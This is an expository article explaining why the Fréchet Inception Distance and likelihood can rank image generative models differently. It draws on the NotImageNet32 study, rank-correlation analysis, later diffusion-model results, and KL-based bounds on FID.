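# Why the Fréchet Inception Distance can swing sharply between generative models whose likelihoods barely differ

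## What do FID and likelihood each measure?

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is the usual score for programs that generate images. It compares summary statistics of the features that a trained image classifier extracts from generated and real images, and lower is better. Likelihood, the older measure, is the probability that a model assigns to real images left out of its training. In *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, Betzalel, Penso and colleagues (2022) followed a set of models through training and found that FID could change markedly between versions whose likelihood-based scores were almost the same.

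### Models with and without a likelihood

A generative model of images is a probability distribution over all images of a given size. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, each from 0 to 255, and the model assigns a probability to every possible combination of these numbers, with the probabilities summing to 1. The training images are assumed to be samples from an unknown distribution, p_data, and training moves the model's distribution, p_model, closer to it. Every type of generative model can produce new images, but only some can also compute p_model(x), the probability the model assigns to a given image x.

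Autoregressive models, which produce an image one value at a time, allow exact computation of the likelihood. The network outputs a probability for each value given all the earlier ones, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the image. Normalizing flows, which turn random noise into an image through a chain of invertible steps, also give exact likelihoods. One can run an image backwards to its noise, look up the density there, and correct for how much the steps stretched or squeezed the surrounding space.

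Variational autoencoders (VAEs) generate each image from a hidden vector. Computing an image's exact probability would require adding up the contributions of all possible hidden vectors, which is infeasible, so researchers compute a lower bound on its logarithm. Betzalel and colleagues used a tighter version of this bound for their VAEs, which is closer to the true value.

Diffusion models start from pure noise and remove it step by step. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2020) showed that this random process has a deterministic counterpart, an ordinary differential equation (ODE), which yields the same distribution of images if the denoising is perfect. The ODE is a kind of normalizing flow, as *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) points out, so its likelihood is computed in the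 same way, by tracking how the transformation changes volume. The likelihood of the random process itself cannot be computed exactly, according to *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022). Since real networks denoise imperfectly, the ODE and the random process produce somewhat different distributions. Strictly speaking, then, a likelihood from the ODE and an FID from samples of the random process evaluate different distributions.

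Generative adversarial networks (GANs) don't compute p_model(x), so log-likelihood on test images is unavailable, as Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) note in *Are GANs Created Equal?*. Instead, a generator network turns random vectors into images and learns to fool a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell those images from real ones. Researchers developed FID to evaluate GANs without a likelihood.

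### Likelihood in bits

Where p_model(x) exists, the standard score is its logarithm averaged over held-out real images. Image researchers usually report it as bits per dimension:

$$\text{bits per dimension} = -\frac{1}{D}\,\log_2 p_{\text{model}}(x)$$

Here D is the number of values in the image, and lower is better. Song and colleagues reached 2.99 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. (A different variant of their model achieved their record FID of 2.20 on the same collection.) Over 3,072 values, 2.99 bits per dimension comes to about 9,185 bits per image, compared with 24,576 for the raw pixels at eight bits each. The comparison with file size is exact in principle because the negative log-likelihood in base 2 is the average number of bits that a lossless compressor built on the model would need, as Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015)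 explain in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*.

Dividing by D makes differences in log-likelihood look small. A difference of 0.01 bits per dimension is about 31 bits per CIFAR-10 image, or a factor of nearly two billion in probability.

Stored pixel values are whole numbers, but many models output a continuous density. Such a model could raise its likelihood without limit by placing ever narrower spikes on the whole numbers. The common remedy is to add uniform noise between 0 and 1 to every value. Theis and colleagues show that the average log-likelihood on the noisy data is then never higher than that of a corresponding model of the original whole-number images, so it is a slightly conservative estimate.

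### Forward and reverse KL

Likelihood is also a distance in disguise. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from data to model, or forward KL, is

$$KL(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_{\text{model}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log p_{\text{data}}(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log p_{\text{model}}(x)\big]$$

where the symbol E stands for an average over images drawn from the distribution in the subscript. It is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. The first term depends on the data alone. The second is the average log-likelihood, so raising it by some amount lowers the forward KL by that same amount, and the model with the highest likelihood is the one with the smallest forward KL. For photographs nobody knows the first term. One can therefore say by how much one model beats another, but not how far either stands from perfection.

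Reverse KL swaps the roles and averages over images drawn from the model:

$$KL(p_{\text{model}}\,\|\,p_{\text{data}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{model}}}\big[\log p_{\text{model}}(x) - \log p_{\text{data}}(x)\big]$$

A toy case shows how differently forward and reverse KL behave. Suppose the data consist of two images, A and B, each with probability one half. One model produces A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time. Its forward KL is 2.33 bits and its reverse KL is 0.92 bits. A second model produces A and B 40% of the time each, and the remaining 20% of its output is garbage that never occurs in the data. Its forward KL is only 0.32 bits, but its reverse KL is infinite. Forward KL penalizes neglected data heavily and garbage mildly, while reverse KL does the opposite, so Betzalel and colleagues call forward KL biased towards "inclusive" models and reverse KL biased towards "exclusive"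 ones.

Theis and colleagues illustrated the same point by fitting a single round Gaussian to data made of several clusters. The fit with the smallest forward KL covered all the data and put a lot of probability on the empty space between clusters, whereas fits using two other distances covered one cluster and missed the rest. They did not test reverse KL, which can't be computed for photographs because it requires the true probability of each generated image. In ordinary practice, therefore, comparing models by likelihood means comparing them by forward KL.

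### The Inception Score

GAN researchers needed something else. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, first asked paid annotators to tell generated images from real ones, but the results shifted with the set-up of the task, and annotators who received feedback on their mistakes became much harsher judges. As an automatic substitute they proposed the Inception Score. It relies on Inception, a network trained on the ImageNet photographs to sort images into 1,000 classes:

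$$IS = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{model}}}\, KL\big(p(y\,|\,x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big)$$

For a generated image x, p(y|x) is the list of class probabilities that the network outputs, and p(y) is the average of those lists over all generated images. The score is high when the network assigns each image to one class with high probability and the images together spread evenly over many classes. It ranges from 1 to 1,000, and Salimans and colleagues found that it correlated well with human judgement.

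The Inception Score's formula doesn't use real images, and most of the score's faults follow from that. A generator that makes a single image per class can score perfectly, as Lucic and colleagues observe. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, give a more extreme example in one dimension. Their data come from two overlapping bell curves centred on −1 and 1. The generator with the best score outputs plus and minus infinity, half the time each, because a classifier labels such points with complete confidence, and the true distribution scores worse. They also computed the score of the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with two versions of the network that classify almost equally well, and the results differed by 11.5%.

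### How FID works

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced FID, though it was mainly about how to train GANs. Heusel and colleagues set likelihood aside because it depends heavily on assumptions about noise and can be dominated by a few samples. They criticized the Inception Score for not using the statistics of real images. They started from the fact that two distributions are equal if the averages of a rich enough family of functions agree under both. Polynomials are one such family, and their averages give the moments, such as the mean, covariance and skewness. To get quantities relevant to vision, they replaced raw pixels with Inception's internal features, and for practical reasons they used only the first two moments, the mean and covariance.

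1. Resize every image to the fixed input size of the Inception-v3 network, normally 299 by 299 pixels. The resizing method can itself alter the score.
2. Run each image through the network and keep the 2,048 numbers at its last pooling layer, shortly before the classification. These are the image's features.
3. For the real images (the reference set), compute the mean vector μ_r and the covariance matrix Σ_r, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together.
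4. Compute μ_g and Σ_g in the same way for the generated images.
5. Put all four into the formula:

$$FID = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Heusel and colleagues used the whole training set as the reference set and generated 50,000 images, which became the customary number. FID reduces each set to 2,048 means and about 2.1 million distinct covariances. The FID estimate is too high when there are few images.

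The first term is the squared distance between the average real image and the average generated image, in feature terms. The second compares spreads; Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the real images have mean 5 and standard deviation 2 on that feature:

| Generated images | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean term | Spread term | FID |
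|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as real | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Too alike | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shifted | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shifted twice as far | 7 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Too little variety in a model's samples can raise FID by the same amount as a systematic shift in their features, so you can't identify the fault from the score alone. If the shift is the only fault, doubling it quadruples the FID.

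With more than one feature, the FID also depends on the correlations between them. For example, suppose two features have equal means and a standard deviation of 1 in both sets. If they are uncorrelated in the real images but have a correlation of 0.9 in the generated ones, the FID is 0.61, even though each feature matches perfectly on its own.

The Fréchet distance is named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, traces the name to a 1957 paper on the distance between two probability laws, which developed a proposal by Paul Lévy. The distance is now better known as the 2-Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a heap of sand, the squared 2-Wasserstein distance is the smallest average squared distance the grains must move to turn one heap into the other. Between two Gaussians it has the closed form above, so FID is the *squared*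 2-Wasserstein distance between the Gaussians fitted to the two sets of features, though papers often omit "squared".

FID fits a Gaussian to each set of Inception features. Heusel and colleagues chose the Gaussian because it has the greatest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, which means it assumes the least additional structure. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) point out in *Demystifying MMD GANs* that Inception features are never negative and that about 2% of them are typically exactly zero, so they cannot be Gaussian. FID compares only means and covariances, so it misses any other difference between the real and generated features. Suppose that a feature equals either 3 or 7 in the real images, half the time each, so that its mean is 5 and its standard deviation is 2. A generator whose feature values follow a bell curve with that mean and standard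 deviation gets an FID of zero, even though most of its values lie between 3 and 7, where there are no real images.

To support FID, Heusel and colleagues damaged celebrity photographs in six ways: noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls, black and white specks, and the replacement of some faces with ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily with all six kinds of damage, whereas the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or moved in the wrong direction. Bińkowski and colleagues repeated the exercise and found that the Inception Score tracked the damage better than Heusel and colleagues had reported, so part of the contrast may depend on experimental details. The damage was also coarse, with even the mildest contamination replacing a quarter of the faces. A score can rank such cases correctly and still be unreliable for comparing two good generators.

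Researchers adopted FID quickly anyway. By 2019 it was the de facto standard for deciding whether a new technique was an improvement, according to *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019). It is still in use. *The FID Lottery* (2026) uses it to evaluate 25 training runs of one image generator.

### KID, precision and recall

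Two later proposals repair particular weaknesses of FID. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID), from Bińkowski and colleagues, keeps the Inception features but drops the Gaussians. It starts from a measure of similarity between two feature vectors,

$$k(x,y) = \left(\tfrac{1}{d}\,x^{\mathsf T}y + 1\right)^3$$

where d is the number of features. KID is the average similarity between pairs of generated images, plus the average similarity between pairs of real images, minus twice the average similarity between a generated and a real image. If the two sets have the same distribution, these cancel. The usual estimator leaves out the comparison of an image with itself, which makes it right on average at any number of images; as a side effect it can come out slightly below zero.

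Because its formula includes a cube, KID compares skewness as well as mean and covariance, but nothing further. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026), which applies KID to computed microscope images, warns that a low value therefore need not mean that the generated images cover the whole real distribution. For example, the feature that equals 3 or 7 and the bell curve are both symmetric, so their skewness matches too, and KID and FID are both zero.

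The score can be split into precision, the share of generated images that look like data, and recall, the share of the data that the model can produce. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues estimate both from 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images, using features from another classifier, VGG-16. They draw a sphere around the feature vector of each real image, reaching to its third-nearest neighbour among the real images. They estimate precision as the fraction of generated images that fall inside at least one sphere. For recall, they draw the spheres around the generated images in the same way and take the fraction of real images that fall inside. They wanted to resolve the ambiguity in the table above, since a low FID can come with high precision, high recall, or some mixture of both. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) likewise finds single-value metrics useful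 for ranking models but poor for diagnosing them.

### Real images in, or generated images out

To compute a likelihood, one evaluates p_model at real images, without generating any. Garbage in the model's output lowers the likelihood only by taking probability away from real images, which is why the second model in the toy case lost only 0.32 bits. FID uses images the model generates, not the probabilities it assigns. It therefore also reflects the sampling procedure, including any guidance, an adjustment that pushes images towards their class or prompt. Changing the sampling procedure or the guidance can change a trained network's FID without changing its reported likelihood.

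A model can also have a good FID but a poor likelihood. Lucic and colleagues remark that a program that only stored and replayed the training images would score perfectly on both FID and the Inception Score. Theis and colleagues note that such a lookup table would have a poor likelihood on unseen test images.

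## How large is the mismatch when both can be measured?

The KL divergences cannot be computed for real photographs, so Betzalel and colleagues trained models on artificial images from a generator whose probabilities they could compute. They released the study as a preprint in 2022 and published a revised version in a journal as *Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models* (2024).

### A dataset with known probabilities

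The generator was Image-GPT, an autoregressive model that Chen, Radford and colleagues described in *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*. They built it like a language model, with nothing in its design to reflect the two-dimensional layout of an image. It reduces all colours to a palette of 512, so a 32-by-32 image becomes a sequence of 1,024 colour codes.

Betzalel and colleagues drew 100,000 images from a version of Image-GPT trained on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. They set aside 70,000 for training and 30,000 for testing, and named the collection NotImageNet32. Image-GPT is p_data by definition in this experiment, so the KL values would be valid even if its images looked nothing like photographs. The results would then matter less for real image generators, though.

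They trained six networks on these images. Four were PixelSnail models of different sizes, which are autoregressive and weaker than Image-GPT, and two were small and medium versions of VD-VAE, a variational autoencoder. They saved a copy of each network every five epochs (passes through the training images), which gave them a mix of weak and strong models. For each copy, they estimated both KL divergences and computed FID, KID, the Inception Score and three variants. Clean FID standardizes how images are resized for the Inception network, while FID∞ and IS∞ extrapolate FID and the Inception Score to an infinite number of images.

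### Jumps in FID at nearly constant KL

After 15 to 20 epochs of training, both KL divergences of the PixelSnail models changed only slowly. FID and the Inception Score kept jumping from one checkpoint to the next, and the Inception Score jumped the most. Betzalel and colleagues write that, among the best models, FID changed "dramatically" with little change in either KL. They show this in plots and don't tabulate the scores, so they give no exact figures for how much FID and KL each changed.

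KL and FID have different units, so how flat a curve looks in the plots depends on the range of its axis, which depends on how bad the earliest checkpoints were. FID could change a lot while KL hardly moves in two different ways. A tiny improvement in KL might always bring a large improvement in FID, in which case both scores would rank the models in the same order and the mismatch would be only a matter of scale. Alternatively, FID might go up and down among models with nearly the same KL, so that the two scores often rank those models differently. A rank correlation can detect such differences, and it doesn't depend on units.

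### Counting reversed rankings

Betzalel and colleagues used Kendall's τ (tau), which compares two rankings pair by pair. A pair of models is concordant if both scores prefer the same model and discordant if they prefer different ones. With C concordant and D discordant pairs, and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}, \qquad \text{share of discordant pairs} = \frac{1-\tau}{2}$$

Suppose KL ranks four models A, B, C, D and FID ranks them A, C, B, D. Only one of the six pairs, B and C, is reversed, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings give about 0 because about half the pairs are reversed, and opposite rankings give −1.

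To concentrate on fine comparisons, they left out the first epochs and ranked the models saved between epochs 15 and 45. Six networks with seven checkpoints each make 42 models, or 861 pairs. (The published coefficients between forward KL and the Inception-based scores fit this count exactly: multiplied by 861, they give whole numbers.) One can therefore convert each coefficient into a number of reversed pairs:

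| Score | τ with forward KL | Pairs ranked oppositely | Share of pairs | τ with reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.89 | 47 | 5.5% | – |
| FID∞ | 0.81 | 82 | 9.5% | 0.73 |
| Clean FID | 0.79 | 90 | 10.5% | 0.72 |
| KID | 0.78 | 96 | 11.1% | 0.71 |
| FID | 0.70 | 128 | 14.9% | 0.63 |
| Inception Score | 0.59 | 177 | 20.6% | 0.52 |
| IS∞ | 0.47 | 229 | 26.6% | 0.43 |

FID and forward KL thus ranked the two models in opposite order in about one pair out of seven. A difference in scale cannot fully explain the mismatch, because if FID always rose with forward KL, however steeply, the rankings would never reverse.

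Whether 15% is a lot depends on which pairs were reversed, but τ counts a reversal between two nearly identical models as heavily as one between a very good model and a very bad one. Only 126 of the 861 pairs compare two checkpoints of the same network. The rest compare different networks, often of different sizes, and many of those pairs were probably easy to rank. If FID had agreed with KL on the 600 easiest pairs, for instance, all 128 reversals would be among the other 261, and FID would have ranked about half of those wrongly, as chance would. The actual split is unknown, but the error rate is presumably well above 15% for close models, which are the ones people need a precise score to compare.

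The scores agree much better on coarse differences. The Pearson correlation with forward KL is 0.82 for FID and 0.91 for FID∞, so a linear fit on KL explains about 68% of the variance in FID and 83% in FID∞. Betzalel and colleagues therefore conclude that these scores capture important trends but are too volatile for fine-grained comparison.

Surprisingly, forward and reverse KL ranked these models almost identically, even though they penalize very different mistakes. Every Inception-based score also agreed better with forward KL than with reverse KL, which is surprising because FID, like reverse KL, evaluates images the model produces.

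### Weaknesses of the experiment

The high agreement between the two KLs may partly come from how they were estimated. Reverse KL is an average over images from the model being judged, but the step-by-step procedure in *Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models* measures both divergences on the test set, whose images come from Image-GPT. Estimating reverse KL from those images requires weighting each one by the ratio of its probability under the model to its probability under Image-GPT. These ratios vary enormously for strings of 1,024 codes, so a few images can dominate the average. If Betzalel and colleagues worked this way, their reverse KL is less reliable than their forward KL.

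A smaller problem is that the forward KL makes the VD-VAE networks look slightly worse than they are, because it is computed from a lower bound on their likelihood. Up to 392 of the 861 pairs compare a VD-VAE model with a PixelSnail model, and in the closest of these, using the bound could have changed which model ranked higher.

All the results also come from one synthetic dataset of very small images, NotImageNet32. The images have to be greatly enlarged for Inception, and by Betzalel and colleagues' own test, its features are closer to Gaussian on them than on real ImageNet photographs. An autoregressive model generated the data, and four of the six networks were also autoregressive. The study includes no GANs or diffusion models. Betzalel and colleagues expected the findings to carry over to such models because FID is not designed for any particular kind of generator, but the journal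 version lists this as an open question.

Finally, the 42 models are less informative than 42 independent ones would be, because they come from only six training runs, one per network, and neighbouring checkpoints of a run are similar. An unlucky run could affect seven models at once. *The FID Lottery* found, for a different kind of generator, that retraining with new random seeds changes FID more than drawing new images from the same network does. Betzalel and colleagues give no confidence intervals for their correlations, so the difference between 0.78 for KID and 0.79 for Clean FID may not be meaningful.

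The journal version added error bars to the training curves using the jackknife, which recomputes a score many times, leaving out a different part of the data each time, and estimates the uncertainty from how much the results vary. The error bars were too small to see in the plots. Presumably the parts left out were images, in which case the bars show how much a score depends on the particular images used, and the jumps in FID are unlikely to be due to chance in which images were drawn. The bars don't account for variation from retraining or for systematic errors, such as the tendency of FID to come out too high when there are few images. The preprint does not state how many generated images went into each FID.

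### What FID∞ and Clean FID suggest about the causes

FID∞ and Clean FID use the same networks as FID but agree better with KL. FID∞ reversed 82 pairs and Clean FID 90, compared with 128 for FID. Part of FID's disagreement with KL seems to come from correctable flaws in how people compute it. FID∞ removes a bias that depends on the number of images and differs from model to model, and its advantage suggests this bias had distorted some rankings. The small error bars are consistent with this explanation, because a bias can be large even when random variation is small.

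Image processing appears to be another cause. Clean FID and ordinary FID apply the same formula to Inception features, yet they rank 56 of the 861 pairs in opposite order. Clean FID disagrees with KID on only 14 pairs, although KID uses a different formula. If KID was computed with the same resizing as Clean FID, which the preprint does not state, the choice of resizing affected these rankings more than the choice between a Gaussian formula and a kernel.

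These comparisons can't show exactly how much each problem contributes to the mismatch. Betzalel and colleagues did not test a version of FID with both corrections, so nobody knows whether the two remove the same reversals or different ones. Extrapolation also didn't always help, since IS∞ agreed with KL less well than the plain Inception Score did. FID∞ still reversed 82 pairs, and this remaining disagreement could come from the Inception features, the Gaussian formula, or real differences in image quality that KL is insensitive to. In the last case, FID∞'s ranking would be the correct one. The experiment treats KL as the standard but includes no human judgements of the images, so it cannot show which score ranked a reversed pair correctly.

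### Two sets of recommendations

The preprint firmly recommends dropping the Inception Score, replacing FID with FID∞, reporting several scores together (such as FID∞, KID and Clean FID), and computing FID on features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. It also advocates NotImageNet32 as a test-bed for generative models.

*Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models* is more cautious and no longer recommends switching to CLIP. It suggests that researchers "consider phasing out" the Inception Score in favour of FID∞, use a combination of scores, and explore NotImageNet32 as a potential test-bed. It acknowledges that these suggestions rest on a single synthetic dataset.

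The advice to prefer FID∞ is reasonable on this evidence, at least for anyone who wants a score that agrees with likelihood. The case for reporting several scores is weaker than it looks, because KID, Clean FID and FID∞ aren't independent. They all use Inception features, so a fault that those features don't capture won't show up in any of the three.

### Likelihood and FID on real photographs

Apparently nobody has repeated the experiment with another synthetic dataset. But several later papers report both FID and likelihood, or a related training loss, for models of real images. A difference in likelihood between such models is still a difference in forward KL.

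The largest mismatch comes from Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Likelihood–Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts*. They combined two existing diffusion models: EDM, which produces realistic images but has a poor likelihood, and VDM, whose training aimed at likelihood. EDM starts from pure noise and removes most of it, and at a chosen point VDM takes over and finishes the image. The switching point is a number between 0 and 1, and a higher number means that VDM takes over earlier. They computed both likelihood and FID from the deterministic ODE version of the process, with 50,000 generated images for each FID. A selection of their results, with likelihood in bits per dimension:

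| Switching point | CIFAR-10 likelihood | CIFAR-10 FID | ImageNet32 likelihood | ImageNet32 FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM alone | 3.21 | 2.02 | 4.04 | 7.38 |
| 0.1 | 2.83 | 2.05 | 3.80 | 7.44 |
| 0.3 | 2.63 | 2.01 | 3.74 | 7.26 |
| 0.5 | 2.62 | 2.82 | 3.72 | 6.58 |
| 0.7 | 2.63 | 6.86 | 3.72 | 7.15 |
| VDM alone | 2.64 | 9.37 | 3.72 | 9.85 |

Either score can change greatly while the other barely changes. On CIFAR-10, moving the switching point from 0.3 to 0.7 more than triples the FID, while the likelihood stays at 2.63 bits per dimension. In the upper rows, going from EDM alone to a switching point of 0.3 improves the likelihood by 0.58 bits per dimension, or nearly 1,800 bits per image, while FID stays at about 2. On ImageNet32, the likelihood is 3.72 in each of the last three rows, but FID ranges from 6.58 to 9.85.

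Random variation is unlikely to explain such differences, since FID rises steadily on CIFAR-10 as VDM's share of the combined model increases. But these are deliberate combinations of two models with opposite strengths. They show that a large mismatch is possible on real photographs, not how often one arises when people train and compare models in the usual way.

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025) give a better idea of ordinary training in *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*. They trained 35 autoregressive models on 32-by-32 images, using seven network shapes at each of five computing budgets, to find how best to divide a budget between a larger network and more training data. The network size that gives the lowest loss (negative log-likelihood) grows as the 0.55 power of the budget. The size that gives the lowest Fréchet distance grows only as the 0.49 power, and the best amount of data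 grows faster. With 10,000 times the computing power, the best network would be about 160 times as large for likelihood but only about 90 times as large for Fréchet distance.

The disagreement is modest, and the exponents come from only five budgets. Yan and colleagues also used a distance other than FID, comparing DINOv2 features of images whose lower halves their models had completed. Still, the distance was quite predictable. They predicted 244 for a model trained with five times their largest budget, and the actual value was 240.

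Diffusion models are trained to remove noise at many levels, and the loss at some levels can improve while FID gets worse. *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) estimated the lowest loss that any network could reach at each noise level on CIFAR-10 and measured how far actual models were from it. Models closer to this optimum had worse FIDs around one intermediate noise level, but better FIDs at lower levels. The pattern rests on only four types of model, but Xu and colleagues used it to design a new training schedule, which lowered the FID of one of the four from 2.24 to 2.03.

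Comparisons between very different models are harder to interpret. *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (2026) compares diffusion models that work on images compressed in different ways, and finds that their loss predicts FID only weakly or moderately. This is partly to be expected, because losses measured in different compressed spaces aren't directly comparable. Improving likelihood and improving FID can conflict, but they don't always. In *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025), a model trained for likelihood has both the best likelihood and the lowest FID in a group of similar models, whereas a method that optimizes FID has a much poorer likelihood.

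The strongest evidence for an orderly relationship is in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026), which fits a formula for a model's remaining error based on network size and the number of training images. When there are enough images that the model no longer copies them, log FID is linear in the log of this error for each network size. A single regression on error and network size accounts for 95% of the variation in log FID. At a given network size, a given percentage reduction in the error therefore brings a fixed percentage reduction in FID, even when the error is only a tiny part of the total bits in an image.

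However, the error in this regression is a smooth fitted curve, not the measured likelihood of each model. A close fit over a wide range of models can also occur alongside frequent reversals between neighbours. In NotImageNet32, FID∞ had a correlation of 0.91 with KL but still reversed 82 pairs. The relationship also does not hold for smaller training sets. As the number of training images grows, FID first falls while the model copies them, then rises when it stops copying and produces blurred images, then falls again.

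## Why can likelihood stay almost still while the images change?

When Esfandiari and colleagues moved the switching point between their two diffusion models, the CIFAR-10 FID more than tripled while the likelihood stayed at 2.63 bits per dimension. Part of the reason is that, for any type of model, the negative log-likelihood of an image is a sum over thousands of pixel values, and an error that ruins the image may add only a few bits to that sum.

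### A model that outputs noise 99% of the time

Theis and colleagues give an extreme example, which they credit to van den Oord and Dambre. Let p be a good model and q a model that outputs only white noise. A combined model draws from p 1% of the time and from q 99% of the time, so the probability it assigns to an image x is

$$m(x) = 0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)$$

The second term is never negative, so leaving it out gives a lower bound:

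$$\log m(x) \;\ge\; \log\big(0.01\,p(x)\big) = \log p(x) - \log 100$$

The combined model's log-likelihood is at most log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, lower than p's on any image. Over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that is 0.002 bits per dimension, which usually disappears when papers round to two decimals. But 99% of the samples are noise, so the FID is close to that of a pure noise generator.

The loss of 6.6 bits doesn't grow with the size of the image. For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, it is only 0.00003 bits per dimension. The same bound holds for any other q, including one that produces realistic images in the wrong proportions.

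Milder contamination can matter too. A model that outputs noise 10% of the time and is otherwise perfect loses at most 0.15 bits of log-likelihood per image. Suppose the squared distance between the average feature vectors of the noise and real images is 300. The noise then moves the model's average a tenth of the way towards the noise average. This adds 300/100 = 3 to the FID through the mean term alone, which is more than the total FID of about 2 for good CIFAR-10 models.

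The lookup table of training images described earlier is the converse case, with good samples but a poor likelihood. Theis and colleagues turn it into a density by placing a Gaussian around each stored image, so narrow that the added noise is invisible. If this model replaces the white noise as q, the combined model produces realistic images 99% of the time, and its log-likelihood is still at most 4.6 nats lower than p's. Combining the same p with either white noise or the lookup table therefore gives practically the same likelihood, although one model produces mostly noise and the other mostly copies of training images.

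FID separates these two models easily, but it ranks the one that copies its training images too highly, even when its output is compared with unseen images. In *Feature Likelihood Divergence*, Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues (2023) used test images as the reference set and DINOv2 as the feature extractor, and a model that copied the training images still scored better than the best real models.

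Whether likelihood's tolerance of noise is a fault depends on what the model is for. Theis and colleagues show that the 99% noise model would still be good at filling in missing pixels or classifying images. For a given image x, the weight that the combined model puts on its good part is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-[\ln p(x) - \ln q(x) - \ln 99]\big)}$$

For a real photograph, ln p(x) exceeds ln q(x) by far more than ln 99 (about 4.6), so α is almost exactly 1. The noise part therefore has almost no influence there, and it makes the model useless only for generating images.

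The noisy model is contrived, but it shows how weakly likelihood training discourages bad samples. Removing all the noise would raise the log-likelihood by at most 4.6 nats, whereas the log-likelihoods of different CIFAR-10 models can differ by thousands. Likelihood and appearance do sometimes go together. Theis and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which models with higher likelihoods were also better at fooling human observers, though it used small image patches and only models trained for likelihood.

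### How much a small gap permits

A gap of 0.01 bits per dimension is about 31 bits, or 21 nats, per CIFAR-10 image. Is that small enough to guarantee that two distributions produce similar images?

The natural measure here is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of images, such as "images with a recognizable animal". It runs from 0 to 1. Pinsker's inequality bounds it by the KL divergence in nats:

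$$TV \le \sqrt{KL/2}$$

In the most favourable case, one model matches the data perfectly and the other is 0.01 bits per dimension worse. The second model's forward KL is then 21 nats, and Pinsker's inequality gives a total variation of at most 3.3. Total variation can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative. It becomes informative only when the forward KL is below 2 nats, or 0.0009 bits per dimension. To guarantee a total variation of at most 0.1, the forward KL must be below 0.02 nats, or 0.00001 bits per dimension.

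Real models are far less accurate than that. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* reports 2.50 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10. A model at 2.99, such as that of Song and colleagues, must therefore have a forward KL of at least 1,500 bits per image, ignoring differences in how the two papers handle whole-number pixels. When two models are this far from the data, even identical likelihoods don't imply similar images, because the models can be wrong in different ways.

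### When a small KL would keep FID low

A small KL divergence does guarantee a small FID if the distribution of the real feature vectors is exactly Gaussian. The distribution of the generated ones can have any shape. The proof below combines three established inequalities, but the combination is original to this text and not a published theorem. Let P_r and P_g be the distributions of the real and generated feature vectors, and let λ be the largest eigenvalue of Σ_r, which is the largest variance of P_r in any direction.

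1. Gelbrich's bound: the 2-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is at least as large as that between Gaussians with the same means and covariances. FID is the square of the Gaussian distance, so FID ≤ W₂²(P_g, P_r).
2. Talagrand's inequality: if P_r is Gaussian, then W₂²(P_g, P_r) ≤ 2λ · KL(P_g ‖ P_r).
3. The data processing inequality: applying the same function to two distributions can't increase their KL divergence. The feature extractor is such a function, so KL(P_g ‖ P_r) ≤ KL(p_model ‖ p_data).

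Together they give

$$FID \;\le\; 2\lambda \cdot KL(p_{\text{model}}\,\|\,p_{\text{data}})$$

with KL in nats and FID computed from unlimited images. The single-feature example from earlier, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, provides a check. There λ is 4, and shifting the mean by 1 gives a KL in feature space of 1/8 nat. Talagrand's bound is 2 × 4 × 1/8 = 1, which is exactly the FID, so the factor 2λ can't be improved in general.

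This bound uses reverse KL, but likelihood tracks forward KL. The 99% noise model has almost the same forward KL as p, but its reverse KL is enormous because white noise practically never occurs among photographs. The bound therefore permits its high FID.

Exchanging the roles of P_r and P_g gives a bound with forward KL, FID ≤ 2λ_g · KL(p_data ‖ p_model), but it requires the generated features to be Gaussian, with largest variance λ_g. The noise model doesn't meet this condition, since its features form one cluster for noise and another for photographs. Even when the condition holds, the bound is loose. If λ_g were 1, a forward KL of 21 nats would allow an FID as high as 43. Guaranteeing an FID below 1 would require a forward KL below half a nat, or about 0.0002 bits per dimension.

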